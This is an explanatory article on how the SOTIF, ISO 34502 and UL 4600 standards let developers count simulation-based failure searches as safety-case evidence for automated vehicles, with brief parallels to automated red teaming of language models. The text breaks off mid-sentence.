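# How SOTIF and UL 4600 credit search-based testing in safety arguments, and what language-model safety cases lack

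## Safety cases, hazardous scenarios and search-based testing

In search-based testing, which engineers also call falsification, an algorithm chooses a system's inputs to try to make the system fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists autonomous vehicles and aircraft collision avoidance among the applications. Real-world tests in both fields can be too dangerous during development, so most of the searching happens in simulation. Developers of large language models apply the same idea to text and call it automated red teaming.

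Developers can fix the failures that the search finds. At release, they also have to argue that the system is safe enough, and they want the search to count as evidence. For road vehicles, three documents are relevant to using search results this way. ISO 21448 is an international standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the vehicle, ISO 34502 sets out a framework for testing automated driving with scenarios, and UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Developers of the most capable language models have begun to write safety cases too, and they face the same problem of establishing what their red-teaming results prove.

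### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), an announcement from the publisher of UL 4600, divides a safety case into claims, argument and supporting evidence, which the developer assembles during design and keeps up throughout the system's life. A very small one, for a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, might run as follows:

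- Claim: on motorways, the system does not create an unreasonable risk of rear-end collisions by braking without cause.
- Argument: braking without cause leads to a collision only when another vehicle follows closely, so the risk is acceptable if the system does it less than once in X kilometres.
- Evidence: records of test drives, over a distance long enough to show a rate below one in X kilometres.

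The argument makes the evidence relevant. The test-drive records are relevant to the claim because the argument concerns a rate and the records contain one. Suppose the developer adds a simulated search that tried 50,000 images of road signs and found none that triggers the brakes. The argument does not connect this result to a rate per kilometre. The developer would have to add a step explaining how the simulated signs relate to the signs along real motorways, and another explaining how reliably the search finds a sign that triggers the brakes when one exists.

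### Hazards without faults

The older standards for automotive electronics, the ISO 26262 series, cover functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. The series assumes that a function is safe if everything works as specified. ISO 21448 covers cases in which the vehicle behaves dangerously even though everything works as specified. In the public preview of the standard, ISO (2022) gives examples of the causes: the system cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, it handles variations in sensor input or weather poorly, or its decision-making algorithm does something that people did not expect. ISO adds that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

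The standard defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from what a system is specified or able to do, as opposed to from faults. ISO accepts that a gap in a specification can be seen as a systematic fault, but treats the two separately because the countermeasures differ.

The following terms come from the standard. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a performance limit that can contribute to hazardous behaviour, such as an uncommon road sign missing from the specification or a camera's limited range. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, including the road, its users and the weather, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that activates a functional insufficiency. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which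 the developer specifies the driving system, such as motorways in daylight.

ISO illustrates these terms with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes at X g for Y seconds. The triggering condition is the circumstance that brings about the mistake, such as low sun behind the sign or a sign just beyond a bend. The functional insufficiency is the weakness in the system, such as inaccurate perception or a classifier that confuses signs with cars. The mistake requires both, so better light or a better classifier may prevent it. The braking is the hazardous behaviour. It causes harm only if the scenario also contains conditions in which it can hurt someone, such as a car close behind, and nobody brings the situation under control in time.

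This account relies heavily on the term "hazardous behaviour", which has no entry of its own among the standard's definitions. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that ISO 21448 leaves the related term "hazardous event" open to two readings, and that the ambiguities spread to hazardous behaviour and scenario as well. ISO 21448 defines a hazardous scenario as one that causes hazardous behaviour, whereas the preview of ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) defines it as one in which harm occurs unless something other than the driving system prevents it. In the emergency braking example with no other vehicle in sight, the scenario is arguably hazardous under ISO 21448, since the car has braked hard for a sign, but not under ISO 34502, since there is nobody to harm. A program that searches for failures needs a definite rule for what counts as one, so the developer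 has to choose that rule before the search begins, and two developers who choose differently will report different numbers of failures for the same car.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and by whether the developer knows of them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four resulting areas, which look like this for the braking system and its road signs:

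| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: engineers have tested the sign, and the car does not brake for it | Area 2: engineers know that the car brakes for the sign |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has tested the sign, and the car would not brake for it | Area 3: nobody has tested the sign, and the car would brake for it |

SOTIF's Area 3 contains unknown hazardous scenarios, which would cause hazardous behaviour but which the developer has not identified. Developers use search-based testing to try to find these scenarios before vehicles encounter them in traffic.

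The full text of the standard is available only for purchase, but *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the clause on the four areas (4.2.2). For Area 2, the developer evaluates the risk and modifies the function if the risk is too high. For Area 3, the developer must reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour to an acceptable level through a suitable verification and validation strategy. The developer then argues that the residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, is sufficiently low. An acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate, defines what counts as low enough, and validation targets are the values that testing must reach to support the argument.

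Reichenbächer and colleagues report that, in the same clause, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, while risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm would be. A search that finds a thousand hazardous scenarios may therefore have removed very little risk if all of them are very rare, and a single common one could outweigh them. Under the clause, the developer also assesses the risk of known scenarios explicitly and uses statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is sufficiently low. Using an optimiser to search for failures does not by itself count as a statistical test.

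The table of contents keeps the same division. In a draft that ISO (2021) circulated for voting, clause 10 was titled "Evaluation of known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)" and clause 11 "Evaluation of unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)". The published edition shortens these to known and unknown scenarios.

### How the search works

A search begins with a scenario that has some of its details left open. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, give the example of a vehicle that drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses the street at 2 to 6 km/h. Engineers call this a logical scenario. Once every open detail has a value (47 km/h for the car and 5 km/h for the pedestrian, perhaps) it becomes a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. The loop then has four steps:

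1. The optimiser picks values for the open parameters.
2. The simulator runs the resulting concrete scenario with the driving system in control of the car.
3. A scoring function measures how close the run came to failure, for instance by the smallest gap between car and pedestrian.
4. The optimiser uses this score, together with earlier ones, to choose the next values, and the loop repeats until it finds a failure or the budget runs out.

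Let *x* stand for the parameter values and *f(x)* for the smallest gap in metres. A collision is a run with *f(x)* = 0, and the optimiser searches for values of *x* that make *f(x)* as small as possible. The score can also measure something other than distance, and Birkemeyer and colleagues describe one method that minimises the area into which the car can still drive.

Search-based testing has an advantage over random sampling because an optimiser can use near misses to choose its next runs. Suppose that the car in the example hits the pedestrian only when it drives faster than 55 km/h and the pedestrian walks faster than 5.5 km/h. Each condition covers one eighth of its range, so if a tester draws values uniformly at random, about one run in 64 ends in a collision. An optimiser can use the shrinking gap between car and pedestrian as both speeds rise to move towards the dangerous region,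 and may then stay there, so that half of all its runs end in collisions. The advantage is modest with two parameters, but with twenty, random sampling may never reach the dangerous region.

The rate at which this car would hit pedestrians depends on the exposure distribution, *p(x)*, which is how often each scenario occurs in real use, so neither one in 64 nor one in two is that rate. The probability of failure is the total of *p(x)* over all values of *x* that lead to a collision. Random sampling estimates this probability directly if the tester draws from *p(x)* rather than evenly across the ranges. An optimiser does not account for *p(x)* unless it is built into the score. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* therefore distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

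Recorded driving has the opposite strengths. Recordings from ordinary traffic contain events at roughly their natural frequency if the drives are representative, but a rare and dangerous combination may not appear in any feasible amount of driving. Even the frequencies are hard to obtain. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to derive them from customers' cars by condensing each drive into a series of manoeuvres with numerical parameters. How best to represent the joint distribution of those parameters was still an open question when they wrote.

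ISO 21448 specifies neither a technique for generating scenarios nor a metric for judging whether a set of them is adequate, according to Birkemeyer and colleagues, who reviewed 159 articles on generating concrete scenarios. They sorted the techniques into five groups: data-driven, optimisation-based, combinational, expert-based and random. Data-driven techniques were the most common, and purely random ones were very rare. The reviewers concluded that none of the existing techniques produced scenarios that met the standard's requirements. The review covers articles from before 2023, so newer techniques may do better, but the 2022 standard would still lack a metric.

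### The same loop over text

Automated red teaming is search-based testing of a language model. The software varies text instead of speeds and distances. The text may be a single prompt, a conversation or, for a model that acts as an agent, the web pages, files and tool outputs that the model reads. If the model has tools, it runs in a sealed-off test environment. A grader, often another language model, scores how far each response goes towards the harmful behaviour being tested for. An attacking program, which may also be a language model, uses the score to write the next attempt. Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader scores as eliciting the harmful behaviour.

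Some parts of the loop carry over less well to language models. A car's speed has a unit and a range, so a tester can say how much of the range the tests have exercised. Engineers call this share of a defined scenario space coverage. The space of possible prompts has no such obvious dimensions. A simulator can also register a collision without judgement, whereas a grader may label a harmless answer harmful, or count an answer as helpful to an attacker when it only sounds that way.

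SOTIF and much red teaming also differ in the intent they assume. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising the car, but excludes cybersecurity threats and any use intended to cause harm. Much red teaming imitates the attackers and malicious users that the standard excludes. Even for cars, the line between safety and security is not perfectly sharp. The preview of ISO 34502 gives the example of an attacker who puts stickers on traffic signs, and it assigns identifying such attacks to security work and determining whether the car withstands them to safety work. But the closest counterpart to SOTIF in language models is an ordinary user or web page that triggers harmful behaviour without anyone intending it.

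### The documents and their current editions

ISO 21448:2022 was published in June 2022 as a 181-page first edition, replacing a preliminary specification from 2019. It extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on the period after release. ISO now lists it as "to be revised" and plans to replace it with a second edition. *ISO/AWI 21448*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives 14 October 2025 as the revision's start date, and ISO recorded the start of the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Because the revision is at an early stage and its scope statement so far repeats the old one, the 2022 edition remains the one to use in late 2026.

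ISO 34502:2022, published in November 2022, applies only to limited-access highways. ISO describes it as conforming to SOTIF and adding detail. It does not cover misuse, the human-machine interface or cybersecurity. The part closest to search-based testing is an informative annex on constrained random testing to identify unknown critical scenarios. "Critical" is weaker than "hazardous" here, because a critical scenario only has to contain a factor that raises the probability or severity of harm. ISO lists the 2022 edition as current, with no revision in progress.

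The series around it has grown, however. ISO (2025) added ISO 34505, which covers evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that ISO/PAS 34506:2026 had been published. It gives developers and authorities a common method for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy. A trustworthy simulator is especially important for search, because an optimiser will exploit an error in the simulator as readily as a weakness in the car.

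UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2020), requires a claim-based safety case and provides long lists of prompts for developers to consider. The third edition, published in March 2023, added autonomous trucks. The catalogue entry for that edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), is still labelled "Most recent". It limits the standard to vehicles that operate without human supervision and describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. UL 4600 is for sale, but UL (2019) approved the release of a voting draft for personal use, and most of the draft is identical to the first edition. The draft is a good guide to the standard's approach but a less certain guide to the exact wording of the 2023 edition.

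Opinions differ on how far the ISO documents suffice without UL 4600. ISO 21448 covers automation up to level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. Still, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 are not enough from level 3 up, where the system takes over the whole driving task, and that UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 close the gap.

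### Found failures and empty searches

ISO 21448 prescribes no method, so a developer who relies on a search has to explain what its outcome shows. If the search found a failure, the developer has learned of one hazardous scenario and can repair the system, but does not yet know how often that scenario would have occurred on the road or how many similar ones remain. If the search was empty, meaning it found no failure, the system may be free of such failures in the space searched, or the optimiser may have looked in the wrong places, and the result looks the same in both cases. How much search-based testing can contribute to a safety case, for a car or a language model, therefore depends on how much evidence a found failure and an empty search each provide.

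## What makes a hazardous scenario unknown, and what finding it changes

When a search makes a simulated car fail, the developer may have found a new danger or only another example of a known one. ISO 21448 covers known and unknown scenarios in separate clauses, so the developer needs a rule for telling them apart.

### Unknown to whom, and at what level

Under ISO's definitions, an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". Whether a scenario is known also depends on who holds the records. Birkemeyer and colleagues found no objective line between known and unknown scenarios, and they point out that a manufacturer and a testing body may each keep their own database. The developer makes the claim in a safety case, so a hazardous scenario is unknown if nothing in the developer's records at that point in the lifecycle describes it.

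A developer can know about a hazard that the driving system has not learned to handle. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as something missing or under-represented in the training data. Once engineers have watched their car drive past a stopped school bus, they know about the hazard, so it belongs in Area 2 even if the training data contained too few school buses for the system to handle them.

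The answer also depends on the level of detail. An optimiser usually starts from a logical scenario that engineers wrote, so the kind of scenario is known from the start, but the concrete scenario it ends with may be new. For the emergency braking system that mistakes road signs for vehicles, a discovery can be new at three levels:

| What is new | Example | What the developer adds to the records |
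|---|---|---|
| A kind of scenario | The car follows a lorry that is carrying road signs | A new logical scenario |
| A triggering condition | The car brakes when the sun is low behind a sign, and the records mention signs but not the sun | A new condition in an existing scenario |
| Parameter values | The car brakes with the sun 8° above the horizon, and earlier tests of low sun stopped at 10° | New values or a wider range |

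*Workflows for safety engineers*, a guide from the industry simulation-standards body ASAM, distinguishes three similar tasks: creating a new logical scenario if the existing pool has no suitable one, adding details such as weather or roadside objects to a scenario, and setting parameter variants.

Even new parameter values in a known scenario may count as a discovery, because the car may behave differently at them. Engineers often divide a parameter's range into classes and test one value from each, assuming that the car behaves the same way throughout a class. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, tested this assumption on an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. They made 50 faulty versions of it and ran the same scenarios with either one expert-chosen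 value per class or random values from the same classes. The random values exposed significantly more of the faulty versions with 80 scenarios, but with seven the advantage was smaller and just short of statistical significance. The faults were artificial, but the result suggests that a system that passes at one value may still fail at nearby ones.

### One failure through the clauses

Suppose an optimiser varies the sun's height, the road's curvature and a sign's position, and finds that the car brakes hard when the sun is low behind a sign just past a bend. Nobody had listed this combination, so the scenario was in Area 3 until the search found it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise what each clause of ISO 21448 then requires of the developer in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

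Under Clause 7, engineers identify the functional insufficiency and the triggering condition. They might rerun the scenario with a higher sun, then with a straight road, to see which matters. They would also check whether the glare blinds the camera or the classifier confuses the sign with a car. A condition is a "potential triggering condition" in the standard until they establish that it can set off the reaction. The findings feed back into the hazard analysis in Clause 6, and Clause 7 ends with a decision on whether the system can be safe enough without modification.

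If it cannot, Clause 8 applies. The developer can modify the system, restrict the function or hand authority over to the driver. For the braking system, this could mean retraining the classifier or requiring the radar to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes hard. The developer then adds the change to the specification and restarts the process from there.

The sign scenario is now known, so its retest comes under Clause 10. A careful developer would also test other sun heights and bends, because a repair may work only at the exact values the optimiser returned. If the car passes, the scenario moves to Area 1. If the developer tolerates a rare, mild failure, the scenario stays in Area 2 and its risk counts towards the residual risk from known scenarios.

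Clause 11 recommends several methods for evaluating the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, including real-world scenario exploration and long-term fleet testing. The repaired failure adds little to the case that this risk is low. Area 3 contains one scenario fewer, but the developer has also learned that the earlier analysis missed something and may have missed more.

The repair can also add to Area 3, because whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system as well as the scenario. A car that waits for its radar may brake too late for a stationary vehicle that the old version would have handled. Test results from before the repair therefore support claims about the new version only if the developer shows that the repair does not affect those results. Clause 13 requires field monitoring after release, which includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate.

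### Cases that are hard to classify

A search might return 1,000 collisions with a crossing pedestrian, all with the car above 55 km/h and the pedestrian above 5.5 km/h. These would be 1,000 new sets of parameter values but probably only one new triggering condition. Optimisers tend to produce such clusters because, as Birkemeyer and colleagues note, they can settle in a local extreme. The number of collisions then mostly reflects how long the optimiser stayed there. The developer should count one discovery unless the analysis under Clause 7 separates the runs, for instance because the camera detected the pedestrian late in some and the brakes responded too weakly in others.

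A failure that the analysts had listed but never simulated is harder to classify as known or unknown. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe Area 3 as situations that engineers have not tested, which would make this failure unknown. Birkemeyer and colleagues, however, counted any scenario designed by experts as known. The standard's notion of a potential triggering condition fits the case best, because the analysts have identified the condition but nobody has established its effect. The scenario is then known, with its result still open. This classification also separates listed failures that simulation confirms, which support the analysts' list, from failures that nobody listed, which show gaps in it.

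Some failures occur only in the simulator. If the real car would handle the scenario, the scenario is not hazardous for that car, and the search has found a defect in the simulator. Optimisation produces artificial scenarios, which Birkemeyer and colleagues want checked against the real world. Until someone reproduces the failure on a test track or in recorded sensor data, the developer has only a potential triggering condition and should leave it out of any count of hazards found. The defect still matters, because a simulator that produces false failures may also miss real ones.

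### Searches for unknown scenarios

The 159 articles in the review by Birkemeyer and colleagues came from an initial collection of 892, from which they removed duplicates and papers on other subjects. They judged the techniques against two requirements that they derived from the standard. A set of scenarios has to cover the operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and it has to help shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. None of the five families of techniques met both:

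- Optimisation-based techniques look for hazardous behaviour directly, but they mostly varied the movements of other road users and left the road and the weather alone.
- Combinational techniques, which combine scenario elements systematically, covered more kinds of element but did not aim for failures.
- Data-driven techniques produced realistic scenarios but depended on what the recordings contained.
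- Expert-based techniques could cover all kinds of element, but they do not scale.

No automated technique covered everything that a real road may contain. The omissions included gravel, snow, motorbikes and a broken bulb in a traffic light. This standard is strict because the reviewers measured completeness against the whole real world. They accept that covering a limited domain is possible, so their conclusion is less damaging for a motorway system than for a car meant to drive everywhere.

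Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, later argued that combining techniques closes the gap. They described motorway driving with 197 features, which allow about 152 trillion concrete scenarios, and tested sets of 7 and 80 scenarios on 62 faulty versions of a cruise control. Redrawing the parameters until other traffic appeared improved fault detection. This is good evidence about planted faults in one system, but the method can only combine features already in the model, so it cannot produce a kind of scenario that needs a missing feature.

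Hodge and colleagues used language models to propose scenarios for testing a simulated robot, which has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote room layouts and another criticised them. The simulator ran each layout 50 times. If the robot did badly (at most 45 successes, for example), the program prompted for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompted for something different from recent ones. The researchers compared 512 layouts from this method with 512 from each of two random generators.

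The robot completed 82.0% and 79.6% of its runs in the random layouts and a smaller share in the language models' layouts. The typical run in the language models' layouts earned a higher reward than in the random ones, but the worst layouts were much worse. In one, the robot hit obstacles 89 times over 50 runs. Hodge and colleagues then grouped the failures by themes in the layouts' written descriptions, such as a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, and treated these themes as triggering conditions that had moved from Area 3 to Area 2.

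The study shows that a cheap search running on a laptop can find severe failures, but it is less clear that they were unknown:

- The instructions already asked for complex obstacle patterns and walls of obstacles, so a dense cluster is close to a condition that the engineers had listed.
- The robot had trained with five randomly placed obstacles of the smallest size, whereas the tests used up to ten, some of them three times as large.
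- Two of the three worst layouts were versions of the same one, which makes them one discovery at the level of triggering conditions.
- The description of the layout with 89 collisions claims that it contains fewer obstacles near the start in order to reduce crashes. A language model wrote this text, so engineers would have to check the actual layout before they accept a theme as the cause.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, looked for new triggering conditions in recorded drives, without an optimiser. Experts first drew a network of the conditions they expected to make a lidar system miss objects, such as one vehicle hiding another. The researchers fitted the network's probabilities to 80% of the data and used the rest to find scenes the network could not explain well. Across their tests, this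 flagged an average of 3.68% of the test scenes. In one test on missed objects, experts examined 62 flagged scenes and named a new condition in 33 of them.

The researchers then added some of these conditions to the network. Adding traffic density reduced the number of unexplained scenes by about 25%, and the experts accepted it. Adding whether vehicles were parked or moving made the fit worse, and they rejected it. The method thus checks the experts' guesses, while the themes in the robot study had no such check. But traffic density was new to the network, not entirely new to the engineers, since Adee and colleagues cite their own earlier paper to support the point that it can affect lidar.

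Neither study weighted its findings by how often the scenarios occur in use. In *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios*, Singh, van Hassel and colleagues (2024) did this during the search, using a score that combines how critical a scenario is, how unexpected it is and how probable it is given recorded traffic. They applied it to a single intersection. Their measure of unexpectedness is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it identifies what a developer does not know.

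### From repairs to lower risk

A developer who has found and repaired failures will want to conclude that the residual risk fell. The full argument runs as follows:

1. The failures occur in the real car as well as in the simulator.
2. The scenarios occur in real use.
3. The repairs remove the hazardous behaviour.
4. The repairs do not add as much risk elsewhere.
5. Therefore, the residual risk is lower than before.

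Each premise needs its own evidence. Track tests can show that a failure is real, and traffic data can show that the scenario occurs. Whether a repair works also has to be tested, particularly for systems that learn. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses, and speculates that bad behaviour is hard to correct in systems that learn the whole driving task from data. The developer can check for new risks by rerunning all known scenarios, but this will miss any new failure outside them.

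Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish how large the reduction is. Suppose each triggering condition *i* causes unsafe events at a rate *rᵢ*, and all events are equally severe. The total rate is then the sum of the *rᵢ*, and a successful repair subtracts only the rates of the conditions it removes.

### The heavy tail

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars to show how small the reduction can be. Each has an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion test miles.

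| | 100 possible surprises | 100,000 possible surprises |
|---|---|---|
| How often each one occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Share seen during the test | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | Much longer, if all the repairs work | 1.01 million miles |

Each car has about 1,000 unsafe events during the test. In the car with 100 possible surprises, the same ones keep recurring, so its developer makes about 100 repairs and removes nearly all of the risk. In the other car, almost every event has a different cause. Its developer makes nearly 1,000 repairs, which would look more impressive in a safety case but remove 1% of the risk.

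A distribution has a heavy tail, in this sense, if very many rare conditions together account for a large share of the risk. Koopman put a question mark after the term on the slide about the real world. The example shows what would follow from a heavy tail, but doesn't establish that one exists. One reason to expect one is that ordinary things can combine in many ways. For example, a car has to treat a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign differently from a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, although both situations consist of a person, a pole and a sign.

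Koopman and Wagner (2020) direct the objection at SOTIF in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. If triggering events have a heavy tail, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios to be confident at release may cost too much, even if the evidence from known hazards all looks good.

Search weakens the objection somewhat, because an optimiser can reach rare conditions much faster than a test fleet can. But a developer would still have to remove 50,000 of the 100,000 conditions to double the distance between surprises in Koopman's second car, which is realistic only if each repair also removes related conditions. If each repair removed 49 related conditions as well, 1,000 repairs would be enough. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) therefore recommends using observed data to hypothesise whole classes of unusual situations, and giving vehicles a way to detect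 surprises.

Koopman and Wagner still consider iterative improvement and field monitoring essential, and build both into a release rule called positive trust balance. Iteration can help when some unsafe events have fairly common causes. Suppose that half of the events come from 50 conditions that each occur once in 100 million miles, and half from 50,000 conditions that each occur once in 100 billion miles. After a billion test miles and successful repairs, the common conditions are nearly all gone, and the average distance between events has roughly doubled to two million miles. In the next billion miles, the developer sees about 500 events instead of 1,000 because the risk has fallen. Progress then almost stops, since each further billion miles removes only about 1% of the remaining risk.

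Statisticians can use the trend in new findings to estimate how much remains undiscovered. In road tests, a falling number of events per mile reflects falling risk as long as the drives stay representative. With an optimiser, new findings may also become rarer because it keeps returning to the same region of the scenario space. Before treating the decline as evidence of lower risk, the developer should restart the search from different points, or try another method, and see whether new triggering conditions appear.

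## Residual risk, acceptance criteria and validation targets in ISO 21448

A decline in new findings may mean the risk has fallen, but the developer still has to show the remaining risk is low enough. The acceptance criterion defines how low it must be, and ISO gives the example of one accident per X km. Its example of a validation target is an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour.

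An acceptance criterion can be qualitative. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with a gust of side wind. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues found that the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy (6, 7 and 9) allow developers to evaluate every risk qualitatively. But if a developer sets a maximum rate of harm, the evidence must include a rate to compare with it.

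### Choosing a tolerable rate of harm

Under Clause 6, a hazard needs no acceptance criterion if people can generally control it or if it causes no harm. If engineers dismissed a hazard as harmless, a search can reopen that decision with one realistic run that ends in an injury. If they dismissed it as controllable, one run is not enough, because "controllable in general" leaves room for rare exceptions, as Putze and colleagues point out.

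For the remaining hazards, ISO names four rationales that a developer can use to set the criterion:

- **ALARP** (as low as reasonably practicable): the developer reduces the risk until further reduction is impracticable or its cost is out of all proportion to the benefit.
- **MEM** (minimal endogenous mortality): the system may add only a small fraction to the natural death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest.
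- **Positive risk balance**: the system prevents more harm than it causes.
- **GAMAB** (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"): the overall risk is no higher than that of a comparable existing system.

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) studied the 2019 version for the US road safety regulator in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*. They warn that GAMAB and ALARP may also need an upper limit on risk, because GAMAB lets one hazard grow as long as others shrink enough to compensate, and a developer following ALARP might release a dangerous system because no affordable remedy exists.

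Clause 7 of the 2022 edition limits such trade-offs. It requires that the residual risk be below the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. For instance, if a search finds that a car regularly fails to detect people in wheelchairs, that finding can block the release even if the average accident rate is acceptable.

Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct how Annex C of the standard derives a numerical criterion for the emergency braking system. The system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer therefore divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by that year's number of rear-end collisions. If vehicles drive 600 billion km and have 120,000 rear-end collisions with injuries, there is one collision every 5 million km. A safety factor of 2 tightens the limit to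 one needless braking event every 10 million km, so the acceptable rate *A* is 10⁻⁷ per kilometre.

This criterion is strict because most unnecessary braking injures nobody, but it is also lenient because it implicitly assumes that the system prevents every rear-end collision humans would have caused.

### The failure-free distance

The next step turns *A* into a driving distance. Assume that unnecessary braking events are independent and occur at a constant rate *R* per kilometre. The probability of seeing none in *d* kilometres is then e^(−*Rd*). The developer decides in advance that the car passes only if it has no such event. A car exactly at the limit passes with probability e^(−*Ad*), and any worse car passes less often. Let *α* be the chance that the developer accepts of passing a system that is too dangerous. Setting e^(−*Ad*) equal to *α* and solving for the distance gives:

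*d* = −ln(*α*) / *A*

For the braking system, with *A* = 10⁻⁷ per kilometre, the requirement depends on *α* as follows:

| Accepted chance *α* | Confidence (1 − *α*) | Distance without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% | 11 million km |
| 5% | 95% | 30 million km |
| 1% | 99% | 46 million km |

According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's own example uses 67% confidence, and the standard prescribes no minimum. Going from 67% to 99% makes the drive about 4.2 times as long. (They give a factor of 4.6, which would fit a starting point of 63%.)

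A pass at 95% confidence means that a car with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. To conclude that this particular car has a 95% chance of being safe enough, the developer also needs a prior, which is a view of how likely different failure rates were before the test. The formula in ISO 21448 comes from a Bayesian derivation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, and with that prior, a pass does mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

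The test also often fails cars that are safer than required. With the test set at 95% confidence, a car twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of completing the 30 million km without a failure, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

A search cannot replace any of these kilometres as evidence that the car is good enough, because it does not run scenarios as often as they would occur in traffic. It can still be worth doing before the drive. If the developer finds and fixes enough failures to make the car five times safer, its chance of passing rises from 22% to 74%.

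### When a failure occurs

Suppose the car brakes for a road sign after 20 million km. It has failed the test, and the developer cannot simply drive further to bring the average down. A test that tolerates one failure takes 47 million km at 95% confidence, and the developer has to choose it at the start. If the developer plans for 30 million km without a failure and switches to the longer test only after one occurs, a car exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, so its total chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

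If the developer modifies the car, the distance count restarts from zero, since the change may have added hazards. Developers can reduce the repeat driving by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues accept replay as a substitute for a new drive if only the software has changed and the developer has validated the replay. A new sensor, or even a new mounting position, can invalidate the recordings.

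Sequential tests allow a decision at any point and do not require a restart after each failure, but they rarely shorten the distance needed when no failures occur. At *α* = 1%, the best-known version can require less than the failure-free distance only if the developer accepts a roughly 92% or higher chance of rejecting a car that is safer than required.

### Dividing harm into exposure, controllability and severity

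The 30 million km result from treating every unnecessary braking event as an injury. Annex C.2 corrects this by splitting the acceptable rate of harm, *A*, into four factors:

*A* = *R*_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

*R*_HB is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E|HB) is the probability that the situation allows harm when the behaviour occurs, for example because another car is close behind. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and P(S|C) is the probability that the result is severe enough to count.

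Suppose another car is close behind in 10% of braking events, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 20% of those cases, and half of the collisions injure someone. Then 1% of braking events cause an injury, so the system is allowed to brake without cause once every 100,000 km. The distance it must drive without failure for 95% confidence falls from 30 million km to 300,000 km.

The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities, and a search cannot estimate them, because an optimiser that varies the following car's distance will concentrate on cars that are too close, however rare they are in traffic. But the search can show that an assumption behind a probability is wrong. If engineers counted all cars more than 30 metres behind as safe, and the search finds a realistic collision at 40 metres on a wet road, they have to estimate P(C|E) again from representative data.

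Dependence between the factors can also make the result too optimistic. As Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise it, Clause 6.3 requires the developer to consider whether triggering conditions and dangerous situations tend to occur together. Commuters often drive into low sun at rush hour, when other cars are close behind. A system that brakes by mistake in low sun would therefore do so in dense traffic more often than one would expect from the yearly average.

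Putze and colleagues find three further problems with the formula:

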